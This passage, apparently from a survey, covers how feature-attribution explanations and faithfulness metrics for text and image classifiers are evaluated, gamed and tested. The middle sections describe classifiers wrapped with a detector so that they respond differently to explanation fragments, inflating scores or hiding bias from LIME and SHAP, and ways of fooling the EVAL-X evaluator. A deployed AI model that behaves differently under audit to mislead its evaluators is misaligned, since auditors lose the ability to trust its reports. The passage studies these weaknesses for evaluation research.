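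Those checks don't test the route from pixels to output, so they can't rule out rerouting. But there is reason to expect less of it, because an explainer has to apply the same rule to every picture, and selecting whole pixels gives it less freedom than mixing them with a background.

### Altering the model

A search on a fixed model can only exploit the model's existing responses, but someone who controls the model can choose those responses. Hsia and colleagues showed how much this control can inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on text.

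Fragments are easy to tell apart from ordinary documents. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector, itself a BERT classifier, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words on their own, or the text without the highlighted words. They put it in front of the original classifier:

- If the input is a complete text, the original classifier answers as usual.
- If it contains only the words highlighted for a label, the confidence in that label becomes 1.
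- If those words are missing, the confidence in the label becomes 0.

In one example, a classifier labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great" positive with a confidence of 0.7. Removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is 0.3. With the detector in place, the confidence on the remaining text is 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.7, the highest value it can take for this review.

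The table shows how the detector changed the scores of explanations that highlight 10% of the words on BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but in this table lower is still better.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before → after (higher is better) | Sufficiency, before → after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
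| Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

Randomly chosen words now score higher than every genuine method did originally, although the classifier's measured performance on complete texts did not change. Because the detector recognised complete texts 99% of the time, Hsia and colleagues conclude that the explanations also stayed almost the same. That conclusion is clearest for random words and for attention weights, which come from a single run on the complete text. LIME runs the model on hundreds of fragments, so its explanations could change if the detector reacts to them.

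More worryingly, the trick could be used to conceal a model's biases. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a similar wrapper that hid a classifier's reliance on a sensitive attribute from LIME and SHAP. Hsia and colleagues manipulate the scores and leave the explanations alone, but they warn that someone could combine a fake explanation method with excellent faithfulness scores for the same purpose. An auditor who receives both the model and its comprehensiveness score from the same company has little reason to trust the score.

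A better search doesn't protect the auditor, because its scores would come from the same manipulated responses. Comparing complete texts with natural rewritings might help, since Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail on altered inputs that look like ordinary text. The detector also had to learn the fragments that a specific explanation method produces, and the researchers trained a new one for each method.

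### Hiding the label in the selection

A different problem arises when a *selector*, a network that chooses which tokens to keep, learns together with a *predictor* that sees only those tokens. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, analyse two popular methods of this kind, L2X and INVASE. The two networks jointly maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x_s)-\lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

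where $s$ is the selection, $x_s$ is the input with everything else masked, and $R$ grows with the number of tokens kept. The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the label for itself and send it to the predictor in code. It could, for instance, keep the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. The predictor would learn to ignore the words and look only at which position survived.

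Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective rewards a selector for signalling the label through its choice of features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature. When the label is uncertain, the selector can signal different probabilities with different combinations of features.

L2X learned such a code for handwritten digits. When it could select only one of an image's 784 pixels, it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the information must have come from the pixel's position.

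The objective also discourages selecting a feature that only determines which other features matter. In Jethani and colleagues' example, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the image and then leave troponin out, because the choice of image already gives the predictor the information it needs about troponin. On three artificial datasets with a deciding feature of this kind, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although it always mattered. Similarly, in De Cao and colleagues' digit-counting example, the smallest sufficient set left out digits that the model must have read.

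To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from inputs in which every feature has a 50% chance of being masked:

$$\max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q_\eta(y\mid x_r)\bigr],\qquad r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)$$

Since the masks are random, their pattern is independent of the label, and EVAL-X does not learn the selector's code. Retraining an evaluator on the selector's own masks would not solve the problem, because the evaluator would learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues also use random masks to train the predictor in their own method, REAL-X, so that the predictor does not learn a code from the selector.

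| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. On the task of recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X's score fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, also close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. These rankings are judgements of plausibility, but they are consistent with the EVAL-X results.

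Most of the optimised attributions in earlier sections are safe from this failure because they search on a frozen model, which can't learn a private code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) applies a similar evaluator to attribution methods in general and describes an attribution as a function of both the input and the label. A method that knows the label can always choose the tokens that best support it, whatever the model did.

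Hsia and colleagues use this gap to defeat EVAL-X. They count an explanation as encoding the label if its author used the predicted label and nothing else about the model. EVAL-X is supposed to expose such explanations through a sharp fall in accuracy, which they set at 10%. They tried two ways to avoid it on film reviews:

- For each word, compute how much more often it appears in training reviews with the predicted label than in the others, and highlight the words with the highest ratios. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, already above the cut-off. With more words, its accuracy rose to the predictor's own 92.5%.
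- Ask EVAL-X itself which single word produces the desired label, and highlight that word. Someone without access to EVAL-X can train four imitations on the same data and let them vote. This passed both of the accuracy-based tests once explanations had at least 50 words.

A word that occurs mostly in positive reviews is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly counts it as such. This makes the word-ratio explanations different from a code based on a pixel's position. But EVAL-X doesn't measure whether the model used the word, so although it remains a good way to catch arbitrary codes, a high score is no evidence of faithfulness. Querying the evaluator shows a more general weakness, which is that a search with access to the evaluator, or the ability to build a close copy, can optimise for it like any other metric.

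### The noise test

Zhou and Shah worried that their beam search might attack the model in the way Feng and colleagues describe, by ranking a word highly because of its effect in one odd fragment. LIME and SHAP mostly avoid this by averaging over many fragments.

Their test adds noise to the ranking. If a high score depends on particular fragments, slightly changing the order should destroy it, because the important words would then leave in different company. They gave each word its rank $r_i$, from 1 for the least important to $L$ for the most, and reordered the words by

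$$r_i'=r_i+n_i,\qquad n_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2)$$

At the highest noise level, $s=4$, two words with adjacent ranks swap places about 43% of the time, and two words five ranks apart do so about 19% of the time. The reviews average only 19 words, so this disturbs the ranking substantially.

All the methods got worse with noise. Beam search declined slightly faster than the others on comprehensiveness and on the share of words needed to change the decision, but it still had the best scores on both at $s=4$. Zhou and Shah conclude that any overfitting to the model is slight, and add that a method with a higher starting score has more room to decline.

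They also compared the attributions with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. A classifier this accurate presumably relies on such words, so a search that exploited the classifier's odd responses should agree with the ratings less than other methods do. Beam search agreed more closely than any method except LIME, although none of the correlations was very high. This check supports the noise test only if the assumption about the classifier is right, because if the classifier relied on punctuation, for example, a faithful explanation would agree poorly with the ratings.

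### Why the findings differ

The beam search on reviews showed almost no problems, while EQO failed badly on images. Differences between the experiments probably explain this, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

EQO has far more freedom than beam search, which only chooses the order in which to delete about 19 whole words and can't add a new word to a review. These classifiers typically take ImageNet pictures of about 50,000 pixels, and a soft mask can set each pixel to any strength, so it can draw something that was never in the picture. When Zhang and McMillan made the masks hard during the search, with ClipGrad on, the insertion score on VGG16 fell from 0.512 to 0.128. This is consistent with EQO getting much of its power from soft masks, but the gradient may simply have been a poor guide to hard ones.

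Averaging probably helps too. Comprehensiveness for a 19-word review is the average of 20 terms, so a single unusual fragment can raise it by at most 0.05, whereas input reduction needs only one such fragment.

However, short texts and hard removal can't be a complete defence, because Feng and colleagues used both and still ended up with "did". The task may explain part of the difference, since a single word such as "charming" can justify calling a review positive, but no single word of a question can justify an answer. Feng and colleagues also report similar results on sentiment analysis, though, so the task can't explain all of it.

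The noise test may also miss failures like the Broncos example. It detects scores that depend on a few fragile fragments, but in that example the model stayed confident through nearly the whole reduction, so changing the order might have made little difference. A model that is overconfident on almost every fragment could pass the test easily.

If this reading is right, the risk for text is greatest when a search uses soft masks on embeddings or can choose from thousands of tokens in a long prompt. A version of the all-black test would be easy to run on such a search. The tester would give it a prompt of neutral filler tokens and measure how often it can produce an answer the tester has chosen.

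## Results on tests the explanation was not optimised for

The noise test checked whether beam search had exploited the classifier. A search can also exploit the details of its target metric. Its explanations would then score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency but badly on other tests of the same idea.

### Four other erasure metrics

Zhou and Shah scored their attributions on four metrics that the search had not optimised. Occlusion solves two of them: whether removing the top word changes the decision, and deletion rank correlation, which uses single-word removals. The third is the share of words that must be removed before the decision changes. The fourth, insertion rank correlation, adds words from least to most important and measures how steadily confidence rises.

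| Method | Decisions changed by removing the top word (higher is better) | Words removed before the decision changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
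| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search needed the fewest removals to change the decision. Occlusion led on two other metrics, but it solves both, so its lead is weak evidence against beam search. However, LIME also beat beam search on these two metrics, narrowly on the top word and by 0.09 on deletion rank correlation.

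The one win, on the share of words removed, is also less independent of the search than it seems, because that test uses the same fragments as comprehensiveness: the review without its top word, without its top two, and so on. The search has already lowered the classifier's confidence on these fragments, and a two-label classifier changes its decision once that confidence falls below one half. Deletion rank correlation uses different fragments, each missing a single word, so it is closer to a held-out test.

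Some tests are useless for this purpose because certain methods pass them by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of checking whether the scores add up to the total change in the output. Integrated gradients always pass, apart from numerical error. Beam search would almost always fail because its scores are only shifted ranks, but that wouldn't show the ranking is wrong.

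Random order scored best on insertion rank correlation, and Zhou and Shah traced this to a flaw in the metric. Words that count against the prediction belong at the bottom of the ranking, so the metric adds them first, and the confidence should fall before it rises. For the earlier ranking of "slow but utterly charming", the confidence goes from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and finally 0.90. The initial drop is correct, since "slow" is evidence against "positive", but it reduces the correlation to 0.4. A better ranking makes the dip deeper. Random orders have no dip on average, so their confidence rises more steadily.

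Zhou and Shah found no good fix. One earlier approach leaves out words with negative scores, but a method could then subtract a constant from every score until only the top word's score was positive. It would get a perfect correlation as long as removing that word lowered the model's confidence. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores barely changed the results.

### Planting the evidence

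All four metrics still judge an attribution by the classifier's response to missing words. Zhou and Shah's planted-evidence test compares it with a known answer instead:

1. Give each review a random label, so that its own words no longer predict the label.
2. Plant a clue that matches the new label.
3. Train a classifier on the altered reviews. It can beat guessing only by using the clue.
4. Check how highly each attribution ranks the planted words.

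A short clue is a single word at the start or end of the review, such as "terrible" or "excellent". A long clue is a sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "I like this movie." A replacement clue changes words already in the review. For example, "a", "an" and "the" become "a" in negative reviews and "the" in positive ones, and all punctuation marks become full stops or commas. These replacements affect 27% of the words on average.

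Each clue comes in two versions. In the two-sided version, both positive and negative reviews get a clue. In the one-sided version, only positive reviews do.

A search can't optimise for this test directly because it isn't given the locations of the planted words. The table shows precision, the share of the $n$ planted words that appear among the attribution's top $n$ words. Higher is better.

| Clue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Gradient | Random |
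|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two-sided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Short, one-sided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Long, two-sided | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Long, one-sided | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Replacement, two-sided | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Replacement, one-sided | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

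Beam search does best when the clue is the presence or absence of text, because that is what erasure changes. With a one-sided long clue, the classifier can label a review positive if the sentence is present and negative otherwise. Removing the sentence turns a positive review into the kind of text the classifier learned to label negative.

With a two-sided clue, removing "I like this movie." leaves a review with no clue, which never occurred in training. Getting a clear "negative" would require adding a sentence such as "Not worth the money!", which erasure can't do. Replacement clues have the same problem, because deleting "the" doesn't put "a" in its place. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search misses this evidence because it can't reconstruct an input of the other class.

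That can't be the whole explanation, since precision on two-sided short clues is perfect. The answer key may be part of the problem. A classifier needs only the word "like" to recognise "I like this movie.", so it may ignore the rest of the sentence. An attribution that ranked "like" first and "this" near the bottom would then be faithful but lose precision. For replacements, the key also includes words that already had the right form. So a gap as small as 0.67 against 0.72 doesn't show which attribution is more faithful.

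Zhou and Shah also measured how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted word. On one-sided long clues, this was 38% of the text for beam search, 32% for LIME and 30% for the plain gradient. Beam search puts more of the planted words at the top but leaves the last one lower, possibly because the confidence has already fallen sharply by then and the position of the remaining words hardly affects the target metric. The plain gradient was the worst real method on the target metric but scored best on this measure for both versions of the long clue.

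### Whether the metrics deserve to be targets

Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency because these metrics are popular. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives a better reason for choosing them. The paper starts from the problem that metrics conflict. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranks last of four attributions by sufficiency, but first by the share of words removed before the decision changes.

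Their measure of a metric's quality is *diagnosticity*, the probability that the metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. With $u\succ v$ for "$u$ is more faithful than $v$" and $u\succ_F v$ for "metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful",

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Since nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, Chan and colleagues compared attributions from LIME, occlusion and several gradient methods with random scores. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. The table gives average diagnosticity in per cent.

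| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Words removed before the decision changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Decision changed by removing the top word | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Removing one word usually leaves the decision unchanged for both attributions, and a tie counts as a failure, so the last row doesn't mean that random scores do better on this metric.

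Monotonicity is a version of the insertion rank correlation that Zhou and Shah rejected, yet here it does nearly as well as sufficiency. Chan and colleagues' version, however, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and it leaves out the empty text. In the "slow but utterly charming" example, this omission removes the initial drop, so the confidence rises at every step. This may explain some of the disagreement.

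These results support the choice of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but ranking a real attribution above a random one is a low standard, and even comprehensiveness fails to do so about a quarter of the time. Some of these apparent failures may be correct, since a real attribution isn't always more faithful than a random one. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$ if each real attribution has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$ of being the more faithful one, but they do not measure $\varepsilon$.

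Diagnosticity is also little guide to how a metric behaves under optimisation, because it compares attributions that were all produced without regard to the metric. Optimisation searches for the attributions with the highest scores, and these may be cases where the metric is wrong. A metric can therefore be good enough to compare LIME with random scores and still be a poor target for optimisation.

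*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits models to make it more certain which explanation in a pair is faithful. It tests metrics for the written explanations that language models give, not for token attributions. The method uses two edited copies of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer, so both should answer "No". The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the first copy, so a good metric applied to that copy should prefer it to the explanation that she is a lawyer.

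Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models. No metric was significantly better than chance (0.50) in every case. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the model's written reasoning, was significantly better in five of the eight combinations of task and model. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking, it scored 0.82 for a Qwen model and 0.28 for a Gemma model. When it recorded only whether the answer changed, its score for Qwen fell to 0.008, again because of ties. The answer key is also right only if the edits to the models worked, which was doubtful on the analogy task. In less than half of the cases there, the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable of the two for the edited model.

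Researchers could extend the idea to token attributions by training two classifiers on different planted clues and giving them the same review, which contains both clues. The classifiers would agree on the label but rely on different words, so an attribution that was right for one would be wrong for the other. Running a metric on such pairs would show whether it distinguishes a faithful attribution from one that merely looks reasonable.

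### Scores relative to the best possible

A raw erasure score also depends on how much the model's output can change in the first place. *Normalized AOPC* illustrates this with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

The correct attribution for each model is its coefficients. Comprehensiveness, averaged over the four removals, is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, although both attributions are correct. $f_1$ scores lower because it spreads its reliance over more features.

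Redundancy lowers the best possible score further. In the paper's example, that score is 0.60 if the model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and 0.925 if it needs both features from each pair.

The remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking can reach on that model and input:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest}}{\text{highest}-\text{lowest}}$$

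Both linear models then score 1. For texts of up to 12 words, the paper finds the highest and lowest values by trying every order. For longer texts, it runs Zhou and Shah's beam search once for each value. Optimised attributions can therefore serve as a scale for measuring other methods, even if one doesn't trust them as explanations.

On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation had a rank correlation of only 0.25. The order of attribution methods changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across all datasets. Zhou and Shah's comparison of methods on a single classifier is therefore unlikely to be much affected.

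*Normalized AOPC* lists eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The objection to such comparisons is weaker for the explanations found by search in that study, because their scores are estimates of the upper limit. The drop in comprehensiveness after retraining was therefore a drop in that limit.

Normalised scores can't be used to judge an optimised attribution, which scores close to 1 by construction. They also depend on how the classifier responds to fragments of text. If it responds erratically, the search can find an order with an inflated score, and dividing by that higher maximum makes every ordinary method look worse. On longer Yelp reviews, the best computed attribution had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT classifier but 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews. The paper suggests that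 RoBERTa fits the attribution methods' assumptions less well, but an inflated maximum could also explain the gap.

A beam width of 5 was enough for most datasets, and the search took about a minute for a hundred-token text with BERT. News articles needed a width of 1,000, possibly because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed.

### Explanations optimised to teach

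An explanation could do well on all of these tests and still be of no use to a person. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, compared automatic scores with human ratings for systems that answer questions and select the sentences supporting each answer. They had 75 crowdworkers rate ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

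Schuff and colleagues also looked for signs of Goodhart's law on the public leaderboard that ranked these systems. Over successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard score and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative. This fits the idea that developers had learned to raise the score without improving the explanations, but ten systems are too few to establish it. The automatic scores mostly measured agreement with human-marked answers and sentences, so the result doesn't apply directly to erasure metrics.

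Ratings are also an imperfect standard. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another. A more direct test is *simulability*, how well someone can predict the model's outputs after seeing its explanations.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, make simulability the objective. A student model $S$ learns to imitate the explained model $T$, with help from an explainer whose settings are $\phi$. The student's parameters $\theta$ and the explainer's settings solve two linked problems:

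$$\theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta,T)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(e_S,e_\phi)\bigr]$$

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)},T)\bigr]$$

The first line trains the student to match both the model's outputs and its explanations. The second adjusts the explainer so that the trained student better predicts the model's outputs on new texts, where it gets no explanations. Training a student from scratch for every adjustment would take too much compute, so the method alternates between updating the student once and updating the explainer once.

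Here, the student isn't given the explanations when it makes predictions on new texts, so they can't reveal the label. In earlier work, the student received the explanation as an input, and some explainers learned to signal the label by highlighting punctuation or common function words, similar to the codes that Jethani and colleagues found.

The explainer combines the model's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and learns one weight per head. This gives it little freedom: for the film-review classifier, it learns only 48 numbers for the whole dataset. The table shows the percentage of new reviews on which students agreed with the classifier, for each number of training reviews.

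| Explanations used in training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Optimised mix of heads | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

Students given 500 reviews with optimised explanations did better than students given 2,000 reviews without explanations. The gains on images were much smaller, at most 0.6 points above the average of all heads. The comparison with integrated gradients may also be unfair, because the students always expressed their explanations as attention, which is easier to match to another attention map.

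The optimised explanations also agreed better with human markings on film reviews, although the training didn't use them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.73, against 0.68 for the average of all heads and 0.53 for integrated gradients. For images, three volunteers ranked the optimised explanations closest to how they would explain the decision themselves. These tests measure plausibility to people, whereas a student model may learn from patterns that would mean nothing to a person. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulability alone.

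### Studies with people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested an optimised attribution for an image classifier on people. The study showed 320 people a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap from extremal perturbations, the mask search by Fong and colleagues. Others saw a heatmap from GradCAM, a gradient method, or from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Another group saw three similar training images with the same label. The table gives people's average accuracy in per cent, including on pictures altered to fool the classifier.

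| Shown in addition | General pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On general pictures, the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant, so whether a heatmap depended on the classifier made little difference. On dog breeds, people who saw the optimised heatmap did significantly worse than those who saw no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Such a heatmap can be faithful to the classifier without helping people catch its mistakes.

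Yeh and colleagues had more favourable results. They report that human experiments supported the explanations they had derived by minimising infidelity, again for images.

There appears to be no published user study of optimised token attributions for text. Zhou and Shah argue that researchers should judge explanations by their usefulness, but they didn't test their own on people. The closest evidence is from *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), in which crowdworkers edited hotel reviews to try to make a classifier of genuine and fake reviews less confident. When the classifier was BERT, popular explanations of individual reviews helped no more than no explanation, but people succeeded when they saw word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT across all reviews. They needed to know how the classifier would treat words that weren't yet in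 the review, and an attribution for a single review can't provide that information, however well it scores on comprehensiveness.

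## Several equally good explanations, and what can be guaranteed

An attribution for a single review can also leave out evidence that the review contains. Suppose the "great superb film" classifier calls a review positive when its confidence is at least 0.85. Its confidence is 0.88 on *great* alone and 0.86 on *superb* alone, so either word by itself is a correct explanation. Redundant words are common in text, so a search for a small sufficient set of words often has several good answers and returns whichever it finds first.

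### Finding several sufficient sets

Write $x_S$ for the input with the words in $S$ kept and all the others masked. The set $S$ is a *minimal sufficient set* for a decision with threshold $\tau$ if it reaches the threshold and no smaller set inside it does:

$$f(x_S)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{S'})<\tau\ \text{ for every } S'\subsetneq S$$

A text can have one minimal set of five words and another of two, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes subset-minimal sets, which meet the definition above, from cardinally minimal sets, which have the fewest words possible.

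Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for several such sets in one input, which they call sufficient input subsets:

1. Mask the word whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and repeat until every word is masked.
2. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold. These words form a set.
3. Mask that set for good and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the rest of the text.
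4. Stop when the remaining words no longer reach the threshold.

Step 1 continues after the confidence first falls below the threshold, because the confidence may recover on a shorter fragment. The method guarantees that dropping any single word from a set makes the set insufficient. This is weaker than minimality, since the set might still be sufficient after dropping two words at once. In one beer review with a high predicted score for aroma, the method found three separate sets, each sufficient on its own.

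The sets can't share words, so the method misses alternatives that overlap. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy model that scores what a review says about a beer's taste. The model gives "Tastes good, refreshing." a score of 0.6, and either *good* or *refreshing* is enough for that score if *Tastes* is present. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {*Tastes*, *good*} and {*Tastes*, *refreshing*}. After finding one set, the method masks its words, including *Tastes*, so it can't find the other.

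Carter and colleagues keep the sets separate to limit the computation and the number of sets a reader has to look at. Listing every set is often impossible. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that even for a shallow decision tree, the number of smallest sufficient sets for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features. The paper instead proposes reporting which features are *necessary*, meaning in every set, and which are *relevant*, meaning in at least one. In the beer example, *Tastes* is necessary, while *good* and *refreshing* are only relevant. This summary fits on one line and gives a reader more information than either set alone.

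### What a single explanation hides

The score would stay at 0.6 if the reviewer had left out *good*, but someone who sees only {*Tastes*, *good*} would expect it to fall. A sufficient set contains enough tokens to produce the output, and people easily misread it as a list of the tokens necessary for the output.

Reporting only one set can also hide a classifier's mistake. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found three small regions of a photograph that a classifier labelled "tennis racket" when it saw each one alone. Two of them contained part of the racket. The third showed part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident about it (0.25, against about 0.23 for the others). A tool that returned only one of the racket regions would not have revealed that the classifier also labelled the shorts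 "tennis racket".

It is less clear how often images have several explanations. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each image into 49 patches and used beam search to find minimal regions that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. They report an average of about two regions per image if the regions can't overlap and about five if they may share one patch. But these averages don't fit their breakdown, in which 79% of images have only one region without overlap, which implies an average of about 1.2.

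They also tested whether seeing several regions helps people. Sixty students saw pairs of partly covered images and judged which of the two the classifier would be more confident about. Those who had a single heatmap got 5.3 or 5.4 out of 10 right, depending on the heatmap, barely better than guessing. Those who had a graph of several sufficient regions got 8.6. The graph also showed how the confidence changed as patches were removed from each region, which is close to what the students had to judge, so part of the gain came from this extra information. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw the regions without the rest of the graph did significantly worse than those who saw the whole graph.

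Sufficient sets from many texts can show how models differ. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network to predict beer aroma ratings, with similar accuracy, and grouped the sufficient sets by the words they contained. Some groups came only from the convolutional network, such as "delicious" and "very nice", which praise a beer without mentioning its smell. The sets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

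More sets aren't always better, though, because masking can create false ones. Camburu and colleagues give their taste model the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The model attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect, so it attaches the second *amazing* to the smell. Masking the first *amazing* and *smell* makes *Tastes* the nearest aspect to the second *amazing*, and the score stays the same. {*Tastes*, second *amazing*} is therefore a minimal sufficient set, although the model did not use the second *amazing* when it scored the full review.

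### Three versions of sufficiency

Whether a set of words is sufficient depends on what replaces the other words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines three versions of sufficiency. Let $c(x)$ be the label the model chooses for a text $x$, and let $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ be the text with the words in $S$ taken from $x$ and the rest from a replacement text $z$.

| Version | Condition |
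|---|---|
| Baseline | $c(x_S;z_{\bar S})=c(x)$ for one fixed $z$, such as all mask tokens |
| Probabilistic | $\Pr_z\bigl[c(x_S;z_{\bar S})=c(x)\bigr]\ge 1-\delta$ for $z$ drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Robust | $c(x_S;z_{\bar S})=c(x)$ for every $z$ in a chosen range |

Suppose a classifier labels "truly charming film" positive, and the explanation is the single word *charming*. Suppose also that the first word can be any of ten, including *truly*, *very* and *hardly*, and the last can be *film* or *story*.

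| Input | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| truly charming film | 0.95 |
| *charming* with mask tokens around it | 0.90 |
| very charming story | 0.93 |
| hardly charming film | 0.20 |

The explanation passes the baseline test. If *hardly* is the only first word that changes the label, the explanation also passes the probabilistic test at $\delta=0.15$, because 90% of random replacements keep the label. It fails the robust test because *hardly* changes the label. The set {*truly*, *charming*} passes all three tests, provided that the mask tokens don't change the label either.

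That last condition matters because a robust set isn't automatically sufficient against a baseline. The guarantee covers only the chosen range, and a range of similar words usually doesn't include a mask token.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Bassan and colleagues extend earlier results on the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient set to a broad class of neural networks. For baseline sufficiency the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The robust and probabilistic versions belong to classes that researchers believe are even harder. One reason is that checking a set against a baseline takes one model run, while checking it against every replacement is itself a search problem.

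Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case. For an input of $n$ features and any $\varepsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to guarantee a baseline or probabilistic set within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest. With 100 words and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that factor is about 63, so even this guarantee would allow a set of 63 words where one is enough. For robust sets, the factor is $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$.

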